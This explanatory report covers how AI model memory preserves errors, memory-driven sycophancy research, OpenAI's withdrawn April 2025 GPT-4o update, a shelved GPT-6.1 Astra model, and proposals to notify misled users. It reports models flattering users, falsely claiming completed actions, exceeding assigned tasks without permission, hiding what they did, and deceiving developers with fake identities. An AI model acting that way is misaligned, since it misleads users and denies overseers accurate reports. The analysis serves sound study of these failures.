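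According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves short topics during a conversation. Users can read, edit or delete each topic. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats, and it links to the ones it refers to. It doesn't save health information unless the user turns on a setting for sensitive topics, and then a notice appears each time it saves such information.

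Gemini stores what users type into its settings or ask it to remember, and it can refer to past chats. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, a label usually appears when a reply uses saved information, but the label is occasionally wrong. Gemini can also use material from connected apps, a feature Google now calls Personal Intelligence. There, Google promises only that Gemini will try to explain what it used.

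Deleting one copy of a piece of information often leaves another. In ChatGPT and Claude, a saved note can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. In ChatGPT, deleting the note does not change the old chats, and the "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often without removing its source.

### A wrong warning about paracetamol

Suppose a man who takes cetirizine for hay fever asks an assistant in March whether he can take paracetamol for a headache. The assistant wrongly tells him to avoid the combination because the two drugs interact, when they have no known interaction. It then saves the note "Can't take paracetamol."

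The note records a claim about two drugs as a fact about the man. It also omits the claim's source, so a model that reads it later cannot tell that an assistant made the claim up. If he has allowed the assistant to save health information, he may see a notice at this point, but the note looks right to him because he believes the warning.

In April he asks what to take for a sore back. The assistant retrieves the note and recommends ibuprofen, "since you can't take paracetamol". In May it writes him a holiday packing list and leaves out paracetamol without telling him. In June he asks about a cold remedy, and the assistant warns him that it contains paracetamol. He answers that his pharmacist told him the combination was fine. The assistant agrees, apologises and recommends the remedy, but it doesn't change the note. In July he opens a new conversation about a toothache, and the assistant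 again tells him that he can't take paracetamol.

By then he has read the false warning four times and the correction once, and repetition alone tends to make a claim seem truer.

An assistant can avoid this failure. OpenAI and Anthropic tell users that they can correct a memory by mentioning the error in a chat, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that fixing one file will carry over to every later conversation. But an assistant can agree with a user's correction without editing the stored note.

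There is good evidence that assistants turn remarks into lasting notes. In an experiment in *Remembered as Brief* (2026), five models wrote notes after a chat on a topic such as organising a garage. When the user had made a certain passing remark, 78 to 100 per cent of the notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms, compared with at most 5 per cent without the remark. The effect of such notes on later answers is less clear. Only one of the five models clearly left out more information when given these notes than when given notes from the same chat without the remark.

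### Repairing the note, the summary, the old chats and the belief

To remove the error, someone first has to edit or delete the note. The assistant may also have written a summary based on it, such as "needs to be careful with painkillers", which can remain after the note is gone. The old conversations are also still searchable, and a search for "painkillers" might return the March warning but miss the June correction. Deleting all of these chats would remove the warning, but also the only record of the correction. The man may also have copied the note to a competing service, since Anthropic lets users export Claude's memory and import memories from other assistants.

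None of this changes what he believes. If he has half forgotten the pharmacist's advice by August, he may tell the assistant that he can't take paracetamol, and it may save the note again, this time as an accurate record of what he said.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, measured the separate effects of some of these repairs. They wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns about a user's plans, preferences and routines, with another model playing the user. In the third turn they inserted a false statement into the assistant's reply. Three turns later they replaced the conversation so far, the memory, or both with versions that had never contained the error. They then repeatedly asked the model, Qwen2.5-7B, directly about the fact. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often its answers contained the error than in a conversation without it.

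| What the researchers restored | Extra answers containing the error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8 | none |
| The conversation | 12.9 | 27.5% |
| The memory | 5.3 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 | 98.3% |

Repairing the memory helped much more than repairing the conversation, but removing nearly all of the error required both. These figures probably overstate how well correction would work in ordinary use. The researchers restored a history in which the error had never happened, whereas a real correction is added to a conversation that still contains the error. The simulated user also lost every trace of the false statement, while a person who had read it would not.

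The design of the memory affects how long an error lasts. The error gradually dropped out over the next 12 turns when the system kept rewriting a single running memory, but it stayed when the system stored each exchange as a separate entry. ChatGPT's summary resembles the running memory and its searchable old chats resemble the separate entries, so an error might fade from the summary but still be retrievable from the chats.

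### When the old note and the correction are both in memory

Suppose that in June the assistant had added a second note, "Pharmacist confirmed paracetamol is fine", and left the first one in place. A later search could then return both.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two models four numbered statements with each question and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. When one statement gave the current version of a fact and the other three were unrelated, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 per cent for the larger Qwen3-14B. Every wrong answer repeated the outdated version.

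These are small models, and the test was hard in an unusual way because the current "facts" were invented (for example, that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*), while the outdated ones were often true. The models may have relied on their training instead. In the paracetamol case, training should favour the correction, so a capable model would probably do better.

Often a stored memory becomes outdated without anyone saying so. For *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios of this kind, such as a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. The best existing model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2 per cent of the questions satisfactorily. In the easier half of the scenarios, it recognised 92 per cent of outdated memories when asked about them directly, but only 30 per cent when the question assumed the old information was still true.

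A user who still believes an error will tend to ask a question that presupposes it, such as "Since I can't take paracetamol, what's good for toothache?" His wording then supports the stored note. With LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems in the test, the search usually found the new information, but 99 per cent of the answers were still wrong when the question presupposed the old information.

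Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that checks which older memories each new piece of information makes invalid, and marks those as outdated. Using GPT-4o mini, the prototype scored 68.0 per cent, while the model alone scored 8.7 per cent. The researchers tested it on their own benchmark, which may have favoured it. Still, the result suggests that it is better to resolve the conflict when the pharmacist's advice comes in than to wait until the man next asks about a painkiller.

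### How one stored error produces others

In the example's April conversation, the assistant recommends ibuprofen based on the false note. If it then saves "uses ibuprofen for pain", the error has produced a second note that doesn't mention paracetamol. Someone who searches the memory for the original claim won't find the second note.

AI agents, which carry out tasks and store records of their work, have a similar problem. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an agent retrieves a faulty record as an example to follow, makes a related mistake and stores the result for next time. When the researchers added errors to the memory of a driving agent, its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks, even though it couldn't store anything new. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) adds that an agent can draw a wrong general rule from its records, follow it and then take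 the resulting records as confirmation, although errors do not always grow in this way.

A stored error can also make a wrong answer look well supported. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the memory of an assistant that handles text and images. The assistant retrieved the faulty records and quoted them as evidence. When the researchers restored only the altered fact, 209 of the 267 wrong answers became right again. A "Sources" list has the same weakness. It may show the man that a warning came from his saved notes, but a note he believes is about himself will probably reassure him that the warning is sound.

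In MemDoctor, a model traces a wrong answer back through its memory and repairs the faulty step. When a record was wrong from the start, the model rewrites it from the original conversation. This works if the assistant misread what someone wrote or showed it. It wouldn't help with the paracetamol note, because the original conversation contains the same false claim. To repair that note, the assistant would have to check the claim against a source outside the user's history.

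### Does memory make an assistant more agreeable?

Memory also gives the model a record of what the user thinks, which could make sycophancy worse. OpenAI raised this possibility in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew that spring. The company had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

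Researchers have since found that sycophancy increases in many models, by very different amounts. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from 38 students and gave five models either the chats or a memory profile based on them. With the profile, overly agreeable personal advice increased by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

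In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as sycophancy only when the facts didn't justify it. They gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message from that user. The profile raised unjustified agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the increase came from information about the user rather than from the extra text.

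*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing what happens to a stored falsehood. The researchers generated conversations in which a user held a mistaken view, and passed them to three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. A model then answered a multiple-choice question with either the whole conversation or only the memory system's notes in its context. The researchers counted how often it switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one. On science and medicine questions, GPT-5.2 switched 1.1 per cent of the time with the whole conversation and 2.6 to 3.7 per cent of the time with only the notes. On moral questions, the rate was 5.7 per cent with the whole conversation and 18.1 to 41.2 per cent with only the notes.

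The small increase is the better guide to how a false claim about drugs would affect later answers. A note about someone's moral views may reasonably suggest which answer that person would accept, but a note about a drug interaction doesn't affect whether the interaction exists. The mistaken views in this test also came from the user. An assistant's own error might affect later answers differently, although a note like "Can't take paracetamol" doesn't show the model whether the claim came from the user or the assistant.

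Bensal and colleagues varied how the earlier conversation went and measured the percentage of moral questions on which the model switched to the wrong answer.

| Earlier conversation | Whole chat | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant supported the mistaken view | 15.5 | 43.7 | 43.7 | 24.8 |
| Assistant objected, user kept the view | 5.3 | 42.1 | 31.0 | 15.7 |
| Assistant objected, user accepted this | 0.9 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

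With Mem0, the assistant's objection made almost no difference unless the user accepted it. The system mostly recorded what the user said, so it kept the mistaken view and left out the correction. When the researchers replaced Mem0's notes with a summary of what both sides had said, switching fell from 41.0 to 12.8 per cent. So part of the problem comes from what these systems save, which developers can change.

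Two other benchmarks deserve less weight. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that models use more deferential wording when they use memory, but its instructions also told the model to make replies "personalized and engaging", which could have produced that wording. *PersistBench* (2026) deliberately pairs neutral questions with stored beliefs that are clearly false or extreme, so it can show that a model can defer to a note, but not how often models defer to the notes stored for ordinary users.

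### Using memory to deliver a correction

An assistant without memory has no record in July of what it told the man in March. If its developers fixed the error in between, it would answer new questions about paracetamol correctly, but he might never ask again because he thinks he already knows the answer. An assistant that can search his old chats could find the false warning and bring up the subject without being asked.

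To correct a stored error, a provider would first have to identify the false claim and search stored conversations for it, including paraphrases. It would then have to exclude users who had received a correct answer or a correction. The next time an affected user opened the assistant, it could explain what was wrong, give the right information and correct its stored note. It could also record the correction so that it could repeat it some weeks later.

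Most of the parts of such a system already exist. ChatGPT and Claude can find old conversations relevant to a new question, and Claude can link to them, so an assistant could show the user exactly which answer it is correcting. Stored information can also help a model correct its own mistakes. In experiments by Bensal and colleagues, when the user had been right in the earlier conversation, memory led models to correct 38 to 43 per cent of their initial mistakes on science questions.

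No published system appears to use memory to find users who received a particular wrong answer and correct them later, and no study appears to have tested whether this would change their beliefs. MemDoctor comes closest, but it repairs the assistant's records without telling the user that an earlier answer was wrong. The providers' help pages describe memory as a way to personalise replies and save users from repeating themselves.

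Such a system would also fail to reach some users. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't create memories, Claude can't search incognito chats, and users can delete their conversations or turn memory off. By default, Claude doesn't save health topics, which protects privacy and would have prevented the paracetamol note. But the assistant would then have to search old chats to find a medical error. Many people might object to a company searching their chats for medical advice, even to correct it.

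Repairing the assistant's memory can also conflict with repairing the user's belief. Deleting the note stops the assistant from repeating the warning, but it may also remove the easiest way to tell that the man received it. Keeping the false claim next to its correction preserves that record, but a model might use the false claim instead of the correction. A better note might read: "Was wrongly told in March not to take paracetamol with cetirizine. There is no known interaction. Corrected in June; check that he remembers." This no longer presents the claim as a fact about him, and it gives the assistant a reason to ask what he now believes.

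## The withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that powered ChatGPT, and the update made it more flattering to everyone who used it. The company withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

### From release to rollback

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
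| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published a first explanation |
| Friday 2 May | Published a longer one |

The system prompt is a set of instructions the provider places before every conversation. A company can change it in minutes because the model stays the same. OpenAI credits its change to the system prompt with reducing much of the harm, but does not say which instructions it altered. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison (2025) guesses that OpenAI removed a line telling the model to match the user's "vibe", though OpenAI had not confirmed this.

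Paying users kept the update slightly longer. On 29 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would reach paying users later that day (quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025).

In Willison's favourite example of the flattery, ChatGPT called a Reddit user's joke business idea "genius" and, according to the title of the Reddit post, urged the user to put $30,000 into it. OpenAI lists more serious effects, saying that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, reinforced negative emotions and urged impulsive actions.

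### How users' ratings weakened a safeguard

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The model's behavior depends on which signals the company uses and how it weights them.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

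An invented example shows how that can happen without anyone changing the main signal. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and training compares an honest reply with a flattering one. The main signal scores the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while user ratings favour flattery by 0.9 to 0.4. If only the main signal counts, honesty wins. If user ratings get 40 per cent of the weight, the totals are:

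honest reply = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

flattering reply = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66

Training now favours the flattering reply, although the main signal still scores it lower.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who hears that his business plan is brilliant can press thumbs-up within seconds, but he is unlikely to change the rating if the business fails a year later.

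OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. To measure how much each one contributed, the company would have to train versions of the model that each leave out one change, and it reports no such test.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI put the update through automated tests, hands-on testing by staff and a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. It also tested for hallucination and deception, mostly to track progress rather than to stop a release.

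The trial was an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. OpenAI judges such tests by users' ratings, which of two replies they prefer, and how much they use the product. Like the new reward signal, these measures don't detect false beliefs that please users. A man who wrongly believes that his plan is brilliant is satisfied, so his rating counts in favour of the update.

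The best warning came from expert testers on staff, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Despite these impressions, OpenAI launched the update because the numbers were good and users in the trial had liked it. It later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

### What the rollback changed

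The rollback repaired only the model, which is one of the four places where an error can remain. Anyone who asked ChatGPT a new question on 30 April got an answer from the earlier version. This reduced the flattery but did not end it. OpenAI described the earlier version only as more balanced, and ChatGPT began flattering Allan Brooks a week after the rollback.

Withdrawing the update did not remove its replies from existing conversations. Suppose a man asked ChatGPT on 26 April whether to put his savings into a food truck, and it praised the plan at length. If he returned to the same conversation on 30 April to ask about suppliers, the restored version would have that praise in its context and, as in Brooks's case, might continue in the same way. Nobody has measured how often this happened.

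The update may also have left notes in saved memory. A note such as "is launching a very promising food truck" would remain after the model that wrote it was replaced.

OpenAI does not mention editing past conversations, checking saved notes or contacting individual users about answers they had received in either explanation. It may have done some of this without describing it there. The remedies it lists all concern the future, including better training, new tests, an early trial for volunteers and a choice of personalities for ChatGPT.

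The explanations were the closest thing to a correction. A user who read one learned that ChatGPT had recently been too agreeable, and might have reconsidered its advice. But many users probably never saw them, and OpenAI admits that it did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The food truck owner may not have known that he was using a different version of the model that weekend.

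Even a user who read the explanation learned only about a general tendency. The debrief in the autocomplete experiment was similarly general, and it made no detectable difference. To change his mind, the man with the food truck plan would probably need to hear about specific problems with it, such as the cost of a permit or the three rivals on the same street.

This makes flattery harder to correct in bulk than a factual error. If an assistant has told a million people to take iron with milk, the provider can send them all the same correction. But if an updated model praises a million plans, it produces a million different beliefs. Some of the plans may have been good, so a message withdrawing all the praise would wrongly lead their owners to doubt them. The provider would have to assess each plan again, perhaps by giving the original question to a better model in a fresh conversation.

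Some of the effects were actions rather than beliefs. A correction could not undo an angry message to a sister or a resignation that ChatGPT had encouraged.

### How many people it misled

OpenAI wrote at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update reached fewer people than that, because it was available for less than a week and some people used other models or did not open ChatGPT on those days. It probably still reached at least tens of millions, since it was fully released for about three days before OpenAI began rolling it back.

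The number of people left with a false belief depends on two further quantities:

people still misled = people who used the update × share it misled × share still misled today

OpenAI's figure bears only on the first of these. Suppose all 500 million people had used the update and none of those it misled had since recovered. If it misled one user in 1,000, 500,000 people would still hold a false belief; if it misled one in 100,000, 5,000 would. There are no data on which rate is closer to the true one. Most people may have asked for recipes or help with code, where flattery does little damage, and many of those who asked about a plan or a quarrel may have ignored the praise.

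Counting everyone who came away with a false belief would also overstate the update's harm, because the earlier version flattered people too. The update is responsible only for the difference between the two versions. OpenAI could have measured that difference in its A/B test, which gave the two versions to different groups of users at the same time. A week later, the company could have asked both groups what they thought of the ideas they had discussed. With random assignment and a large enough sample, the difference between the groups' answers would have been an estimate of the harm. The metrics OpenAI lists for such tests do not include what users believe.

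Doctors also lack figures on how often delusions develop during long exchanges with chatbots. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, presume that such cases are infrequent, but call this judgement provisional because nobody has carried out epidemiological or surveillance studies. They think milder shifts in conviction are more common. These would be harder to count, since a person who has become somewhat too sure of an idea has no reason to see a doctor.

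Morrin and colleagues also describe what happens when patients stop using a chatbot, the closest clinical parallel to a rollback. A short break may weaken some patients' conviction. In others the delusion persists, which the researchers think may indicate an underlying vulnerability to psychosis. Losing the chatbot's reassurance may therefore be enough to weaken a false belief in some people, but these are clinical observations without a comparison group, and the patients were far more seriously affected than the man with the food truck.

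### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o stayed in use long after the rollback. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because many of them protested. The restored model was the version that GPT-5 had replaced, not the withdrawn April update. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The protests, like the A/B test, do not show that GPT-4o was harmless, and for the same reason. People can miss a model because it was useful, kind to them or agreed with them, and someone it had misled would have as much reason as anyone to want it back. Retiring GPT-4o had the same limits as the rollback.

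### A model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had been due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

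GPT-6.1 Astra had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, about two failings: the model went beyond its assigned tasks without asking permission, and it tried to hide what it had or had not done.

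The second failing would have given users false beliefs that are particularly hard to remedy. Suppose a woman asks such a model to back up her photographs before she wipes her old phone, and it falsely reports that it has finished. She has no reason to doubt the report, and once she has wiped the phone, a correction cannot recover the pictures. ChatGPT made the same type of error when it falsely claimed to have reported Brooks's conversation to OpenAI.

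The decision fits OpenAI's promise, in its explanation of 2 May 2025, to block launches over problems such as deception, hallucination and personality even when A/B test results looked good. By September 2026 it had gone further. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the model before the one it shelved, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can stop a model even before staff begin using it.

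None of this shows that the company's tests would now catch an update like the one of April 2025. The failings Jain described were deception and exceeding instructions, and a model can flatter people without doing either. A model can also pass the tests and still be dishonest. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulated tests, that model created fake identities and used them to deceive software developers.

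Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but that a private company should not make that decision. A company loses money when it holds back its best model, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. The events of April 2025 partly support him, because OpenAI trusted its users' enthusiasm over its own testers' doubts. A government regulator would not have had the same commercial reason to do so, but without a test for sycophancy, it might have seen the same good results.

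### What prevention can and cannot do

Withholding a faulty model prevents it from misleading users, while rolling it back after release can leave users with the false beliefs it gave them. To correct those beliefs, someone would have to search old conversations, work out what each person now believes and persuade them that the praise was undeserved.

A company that withholds a model on weak evidence to prevent harm also withholds the model's benefits. In April 2025, the case for waiting was a few testers' sense that something was off. Waiting a week to test for sycophancy would have delayed some improvements, but launching exposed a large share of ChatGPT's users to advice that the company could not later find a simple way to correct. When launching could do so much more harm than waiting, even a vague warning can justify a delay.

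OpenAI concedes that its evaluations cannot catch every problem and that real use helps it find them, so some users will encounter problems before the company knows about them. A model may also behave well in the short exchanges of a test but badly in the third week of a conversation like Brooks's. The early trial for volunteers that OpenAI proposed would at least limit how many people are exposed to such faults. If the company also recorded who took part and which version answered them, it would know whose conversations to check when a fault was found.

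## The attorneys general's demand that misled users be told

OpenAI replaced its flattering GPT-4o update within days but doesn't appear to have contacted the people the update had misled. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, asked OpenAI and 12 other AI companies to contact misled users in future.

### What the letter asks for

The Attorneys General (2025) list 16 safeguards against sycophantic and "delusional" outputs in their letter of 9 December. The tenth is that companies should "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" who received potentially harmful outputs of either kind. The ninth is that they should log incidents publicly and publish how quickly they detect and respond to them (for example, within 24 hours for high-risk outputs). The third is that they should recall a product if they can't stop dangerous outputs. A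 footnote refers to a US Consumer Product Safety Commission checklist for manufacturers as a model of a good recall.

The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to these changes by 16 January 2026. The letter has no legal force of its own, but they argue that a company without adequate safeguards may be breaking existing state laws, such as those that require warnings about known risks. The signatories represent 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). California's attorney general did not sign, although 11 of the 13 companies have California addresses.

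The duty to notify depends on an extremely broad definition of "delusional" output, which covers any output that is false or likely to mislead the user, including one in which a chatbot presents itself as human. Suppose a man asks an assistant ten questions a day and 1 per cent of the answers are false. He gets about three false answers a month, and most of them probably don't matter. He would have to be notified about each one if the duty weren't limited to "potentially harmful" outputs, a term the letter doesn't define.

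European data protection law has a clearer threshold for a similar duty. A company must tell people about a breach of their data when the breach is likely to put them at high risk. A provider could limit notices to errors about health, money, law or physical safety that a user may still be acting on. It would then notify users about the advice to take iron tablets with milk but not about a wrong date for a battle.

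The words "likely to mislead" are worth keeping, because they cover paltering, which a duty limited to false statements would miss.

### The fertility app behind the proposal

Much of the list matches, often word for word, a brief that Georgetown Law (2025) published five weeks earlier. Its three authors had all worked for federal consumer protection agencies. They proposed that companies notify users "following a 'Flo notice' model with specific examples". The attorneys general kept the demand for notice but left out the Flo model and the specific examples.

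Flo Health makes Flo, an app for tracking periods and fertility. The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2021), alleged that the company misled users while passing their health information to other companies, and stopped sharing it only after a news article exposed the practice in February 2019. In a settlement announced in January 2021, Flo Health agreed to tell affected users about the disclosure and to have the recipients destroy the data. Covington's *FTC Reaches Settlement with Digital Health App* (2021) explains that the settlement included the text of the notice, which the company had to email to users and post on its website.

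Leaving out the specific examples weakened the proposal. A company could satisfy the letter's wording by telling millions of people that they may have received overly agreeable answers. Such a notice would be about as general as the debrief that failed in the autocomplete experiment. A notice with examples would at least show a user what kind of answer to look for, though a notice about the answer she received would be better.

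### Replies, lawsuits and new laws

OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter, Microsoft declined to comment, and Google and Character Technologies did not respond, according to Friedman (2025) in *Tech Companies Should Curb 'Sycophantic and Delusional' AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*. None of the 13 companies appears to have publicly committed to notifying misled users.

Several states then turned to subpoenas and lawsuits. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI received a subpoena from a group of states investigating user safety, and said it would respond constructively. The states sought documents on model sycophancy, among other subjects, according to a TechCrunch story by Ha. By October at least eight states were suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging among other things that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical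 advice and encouraged paranoia. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) names the eight, five of which had signed the letter. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

Florida had sued OpenAI separately in June. State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* lists the state's demands, including damages, penalties and court orders about the company's conduct. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, from the US privacy organisation EPIC, also lists limits on collecting children's data. Neither summary mentions telling past users which answers were wrong. A settlement could still require it, as Flo's did.

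The new state laws on chatbots mostly concern what a user learns during a conversation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, California's SB 243 requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it human, and to have procedures for conversations about suicide. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes similar duties in New York and Washington. Another California bill, SB 1119, would let members of the public report child safety incidents to the operator, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

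A bill before the New York State Legislature comes closer to rewarding a correction. It would prevent a business from disclaiming liability when its chatbot's false or misleading information causes demonstrable harm. The business would not be liable if it corrected the information and "substantially or completely cured the harm" within 30 days of notice. The Senate version, which has a similar exemption, had been in committee since January 2026 when BillTrack50 (2025) recorded its status.

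If the bill covered the assistant that recommended milk, the provider could tell the woman about calcium within a day of her complaint. Restoring her iron could take months, so the provider might still miss the deadline. The bill would also give the provider no reason to look for other users who received the same advice but did not complain.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, to national regulators. If such a system breaks the Act's rules, the provider must also inform its distributors and the organisations that use it. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. None of these rules requires companies to notify the person who received the harmful answer. A false belief that has not yet hurt anyone would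 also seldom count as a serious incident.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, goes further in recommending that organisations communicate incidents and errors to those involved with a system, including affected communities. But the framework is voluntary, and a company could follow that advice with a public post that most affected users never see.

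### Comparison with breach notices and recalls

A breach notice reports a fact that the recipient had no reason to dispute. In a separate FTC (2021) statement on the Flo case, two commissioners argued that such notices help because consumers can respond by switching to another product. A user who learns that an app shared her data can do this without first giving up a belief, but the woman with the iron tablets has to give one up, and after a month she may also have to break a breakfast habit.

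The affected people are also easier to identify after a data breach, because the company has a list of the accounts in the leaked database. There is no comparable list of the people an assistant told to drink milk, since the advice may appear in thousands of conversations in different words.

Unlike a toaster recall, a chatbot recall also doesn't depend on owners responding. A chatbot runs on the provider's own computers, so OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update from every user in about a day. The withdrawal didn't require changing anyone's beliefs, so a company could carry out the recall in the letter perfectly without correcting any of the false beliefs it had caused.

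Response rates for both kinds of notice suggest that many people would ignore a message about an old answer. In a 2016 survey by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, about 62 per cent of people who remembered a breach notice said they had accepted free credit monitoring. At a 2017 workshop, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission said consumers responded to recalls for about 6 per cent of the recalled products they had bought.

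Neither figure predicts how well a notice to users would work. RAND's figure excludes people who overlooked or forgot the notice, which makes the response look better. The recall figure includes cheap products that owners had already thrown away. Many recalls also reach buyers only through general publicity, because the seller doesn't know who bought the product, whereas an AI provider can usually reach its users through their accounts.

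Even so, the effect of a correction on everyone who received an error depends on how many of them read it:

reversal share among all misled users = share who read the notice × reversal share among those who read it

Suppose half the users read a notice about milk, and it reverses 0.8 of the rise in their belief. If the other half's belief doesn't change, and the error had affected both halves equally, the notice reverses 0.4 of the rise across all users. If half of the notice's effect wears off within a month, that falls to 0.2. Doubling the number of readers would help as much as doubling the effect on each reader.

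### A procedure for correcting users

Research on corrections gives stronger support to some parts of a procedure for telling users they were misled than to other parts. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on users of a real assistant.

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Find the users who received the error | Inferred | Classifiers have flagged flattering replies in a stored conversation, but not for sending notices |
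| Stop the error | Tested on systems | OpenAI's rollback changed ChatGPT's later answers |
| Repair saved memory | Tested with simulated users | Restoring the memory removed 70 per cent of the extra wrong answers; restoring the conversation as well removed 98 per cent |
| Name the false claim | Tested on readers | Headline corrections that gave both the false and the true detail led to the lowest belief after a week and a month |
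| Supply the true account | Tested on readers, with mixed results | It greatly reduced false inferences in the original fire experiments, but showed no clear extra benefit in a later one |
| Deliver it in the same product | Partly tested | A chatbot that corrected itself kept more trust than one that others corrected, but nobody compared a message in the product with an email |
| Repeat it | Partly tested | Several retractions worked better than one after a repeated error, and reminders extended the effect of fact-checks |
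| Retest a sample later | Inferred | Researchers measure beliefs this way, but no provider appears to have done so after an incident |

The order of the first three steps matters. A provider should record which accounts received the error before it deletes saved notes, because those notes may be the easiest evidence to find. It should also stop the error before it contacts anyone. Otherwise a user who reads the notice and asks the assistant to explain it may get the wrong advice again.

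Finding the users is harder than it sounds, because even an accurate search produces many false alarms when the error is rare. Suppose a provider searches 10 million conversations, and 10,000 of them contain the advice about milk. Its classifier detects 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

correctly flagged = 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500

wrongly flagged = 0.01 × 9,990,000 = 99,900

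About 91 per cent of the notices would go to people who never received the advice. If the provider checked every flagged conversation with a second test that was equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 9,025 correct flags and 999 wrong ones would remain, so about 10 per cent of the notices would be false alarms. But two language models might misread the same passages, so the real improvement would probably be smaller. Trained staff could check a random sample of the flagged passages to measure the error rate before any notices go out.

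The notice can be short. The woman might read: "On 3 March this assistant told you to take your iron tablets with milk. That was wrong. The calcium in milk reduces how much iron you absorb, so take them with water instead." It could link to the original conversation. If she has been drinking milk with the tablets for months, the notice should also suggest that she tell her doctor or pharmacist. That suggestion gives her something to do, which the two FTC commissioners valued in Flo's notice.

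Sending the notice within the assistant has practical advantages. An unexpected email about a medical mistake, with a link, looks like a scam, and it might appear on a screen that other people can see. The assistant can show the message after the user logs in, and she can ask it questions. If she hasn't opened the app for a week, an email saying only that an important correction is waiting would be a reasonable compromise.

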